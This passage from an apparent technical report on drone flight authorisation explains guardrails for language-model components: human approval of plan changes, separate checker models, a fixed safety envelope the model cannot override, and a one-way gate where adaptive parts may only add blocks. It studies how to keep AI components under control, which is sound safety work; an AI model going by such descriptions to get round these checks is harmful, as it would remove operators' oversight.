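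When a clue arrives, the system multiplies the probability of the strategy it supports by 1 + γ, where γ reflects the clue's relevance and the system's confidence, and then rescales all five probabilities to add up to 100%. For a red hat that matches the missing child's, γ is 0.8. In the left-hand column, this raises waterways from 12% to about 20% and lowers the leading strategy only to 59%. A person would still have to approve a switch of strategy. In the researchers' simulated search, an operator approved a switch to the lake after such a clue, and the drones found the child on the shore.

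The second guardrail weighs an action's benefits against the time and other resources it takes. A drone may make a two-minute detour to look at a red object in a tree without asking, but a person or the swarm's central planner decides whether it makes a detour that takes far more resources. The third uses separate language models to check the plan for safety, legal and ethical problems. If their assessments conflict, the plan goes to the operator. Finally, a fixed *safety envelope* sets limits on altitude, distance, battery reserve and permitted areas that a language model cannot override. People can also monitor and intervene throughout.

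The entropy rule would be a mistake in an authorisation gate. It gives the drone more freedom when uncertainty is higher, which makes sense when several search areas look equally promising and a wrong choice only wastes some time. But uncertainty about whether a launch is safe is a reason to involve a person. The cost–benefit test and the fixed envelope would be easier to adapt to a gate.

The evidence for this design is limited. Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested it in a simplified simulation and set many of its values by their own judgement. They report that it behaved as expected, but not how often the guardrails failed or stopped a useful action. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a similar design for military drones, in which a fixed layer checks every proposed action against safety policies, geographical limits and human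 authorisation. It explains the company's design philosophy and contains no test results.

### Assurance cases and seven kinds of doubt

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues are developing one for an automated flight authorisation system, which uses mission details, environmental conditions and the operator's qualifications to decide whether a drone may fly (*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, 2025). Their main claim is that the drone can safely complete its mission in the specified conditions.

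A *defeater* is a reason to doubt part of the argument. For the claim that the battery has enough charge for the flight, one defeater is that nobody has calibrated the battery monitor. Gohar and colleagues collected defeaters from ten papers and sorted them into seven kinds:

| Kind of doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Treating a gust forecast of 17.9 m/s as safely below an 18 m/s limit |
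| Context | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Validity of the evidence | The tests behind the wind limit did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not cover the communications system |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
| Adversary | Somebody deliberately jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

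A designer can work through the list for each check. The first row is a reason to include a review band, and the third is a reason to ask the manufacturer how it tested the drone. Some doubts lead to a new check, while others remain risks that somebody has to accept openly.

The list also applies to adaptive parts, which introduce doubts of their own. One of the paper's examples is a wind model whose training data did not include the local effects of tall buildings. If such a model replaces a fixed limit, the doubt shifts from the limit to the training data.

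The categories overlap, and Gohar and colleagues warn that relying on a list could make analysts less likely to think of new problems. They have not yet tested with users whether the list helps. The paper also gives no figures for how well the authorisation system decides, so it can guide questions about such a system but is not evidence that one works.

### Adaptive judgement that can only stop a mission

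A one-way design lets adaptive judgement add a review or a block, but never remove one. The gate runs the fixed rules and the adaptive part separately and takes the more restrictive result, as it does with any two checks.

This gate automatically approves only missions that the fixed rules would also have approved. The adaptive part therefore cannot create a new automatic false go, even if it is badly trained, produces fabricated facts or is controlled by an attacker. An engineer can establish this from the combining rule without understanding how the adaptive part works. Launch teams give people a similar role when they let a weather officer report a hazard that the lightning rules do not cover.

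The cost is more false blocks. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 requests are unsafe, and that the fixed rules err on 5% of each kind. The adaptive part stops half of the unsafe missions that the rules missed, and wrongly stops 3% of the safe ones that they passed. In a two-way version, it can also cancel blocks. It then releases half of the safe missions that the rules blocked, but also 5% of the unsafe ones. (All these figures are invented.)

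| Design | Unsafe missions approved | Safe missions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 100 | 4,900 |
| One-way: may add a block | 50 | 7,693 |
| Two-way: may add or cancel a block | 145 | 5,243 |

The one-way version stops 2,793 extra safe missions to prevent 50 false gos, or about 56 for each false go prevented. At the earlier example's costs of 100,000 for a false go and 200 for a false block, this saves 5 million and costs about 560,000. If a false go cost only 5,000, it would save 250,000, which is less than the cost of the extra false blocks.

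If the adaptive part can cancel blocks, it releases 2,450 safe missions, worth 490,000, but also 95 unsafe ones that the rules had caught. To break even, it would have to release fewer than five of the 1,900 unsafe missions that the rules blocked, an error rate of about 0.26%. An operator can't demonstrate a rate that low with a few dozen test cases. With enough evidence, the case for cancelling could become strong, particularly for rescue flights, where a false block may lead to a death. Using that evidence to revise the limit for everyone, as the lightning panel does, would still be safer than waiving the limit during a single request.

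Sending the missions that the adaptive part flags to a reviewer costs less than blocking them at once. At 20 per review, the 2,843 extra cases cost about 57,000 instead of 560,000. But if the reviewer releases 10% of the 50 unsafe missions among them, the five extra false gos cost 500,000, which uses up nearly all of the saving. The reviewer would also see 56 false alarms for every unsafe mission, which is likely to encourage careless approvals.

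The guarantee has some gaps that a designer needs to close:

- **Inputs to the fixed rules.** If a learned model supplies the battery consumption and its estimate is too low, a mission that should be blocked passes the power check. The gate can use the higher of the learned estimate and a conservative fixed one.
- **Reassurance.** A reviewer who sees "no concerns" from a language model may approve a doubtful mission because of automation bias. The screen should show the adaptive part's concerns but none of its favourable opinions.
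- **Looser limits.** Managers may relax the fixed rules because they expect the adaptive part to catch the rest. They should test the fixed rules on their own before every such change.

If the adaptive layer returns no result, the gate could continue with the fixed rules and be no less safe than it was before the operator added that layer. This is acceptable for a short outage if the outage is recorded. But if the operator has come to depend on the layer for a hazard such as icing, the gate should treat a missing result as unknown and send the mission to a person.

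For most gates, the adaptive part should at first only be able to send missions to human review. An operator can then count how many of the problems it flags are real before letting it block missions.

### Comparison of the approaches

| | Typical errors | Explanation | Testing | Upkeep | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | False blocks from strict limits; false gos from hazards without a check | The exact rule and value | Proofs, and tests around each limit | People revise the limits and data sources | Miss anything outside their inputs |
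| **Human expert** | Weighs facts inconsistently; may give way to haste or pressure | Can answer questions, but may leave out the real reason | Hidden test cases; results vary between people | Training and regular practice | Can notice a new hazard and investigate |
| **Learned model** | Mistakes after sudden changes or with rare hazards | Often a score that is hard to interpret | Past records, which lack outcomes for blocked missions | Retraining, then testing again | Applies old patterns, sometimes wrongly |
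| **Language model** | Plausible but unsupported answers; may change its answer on a repeat | Readable, but somebody must check the sources | Repeated runs on cases that experts have labelled | New tests after each change of model or instructions | Can interpret unfamiliar text, with uncertain reliability |
| **One-way combination** | Fewer false gos, more false blocks or reviews | Exact for hard limits, weaker for added concerns | Proofs for the rules, and counts of real and false alarms | Both parts need maintenance | Can stop a mission for an unforeseen reason, but cannot release one |
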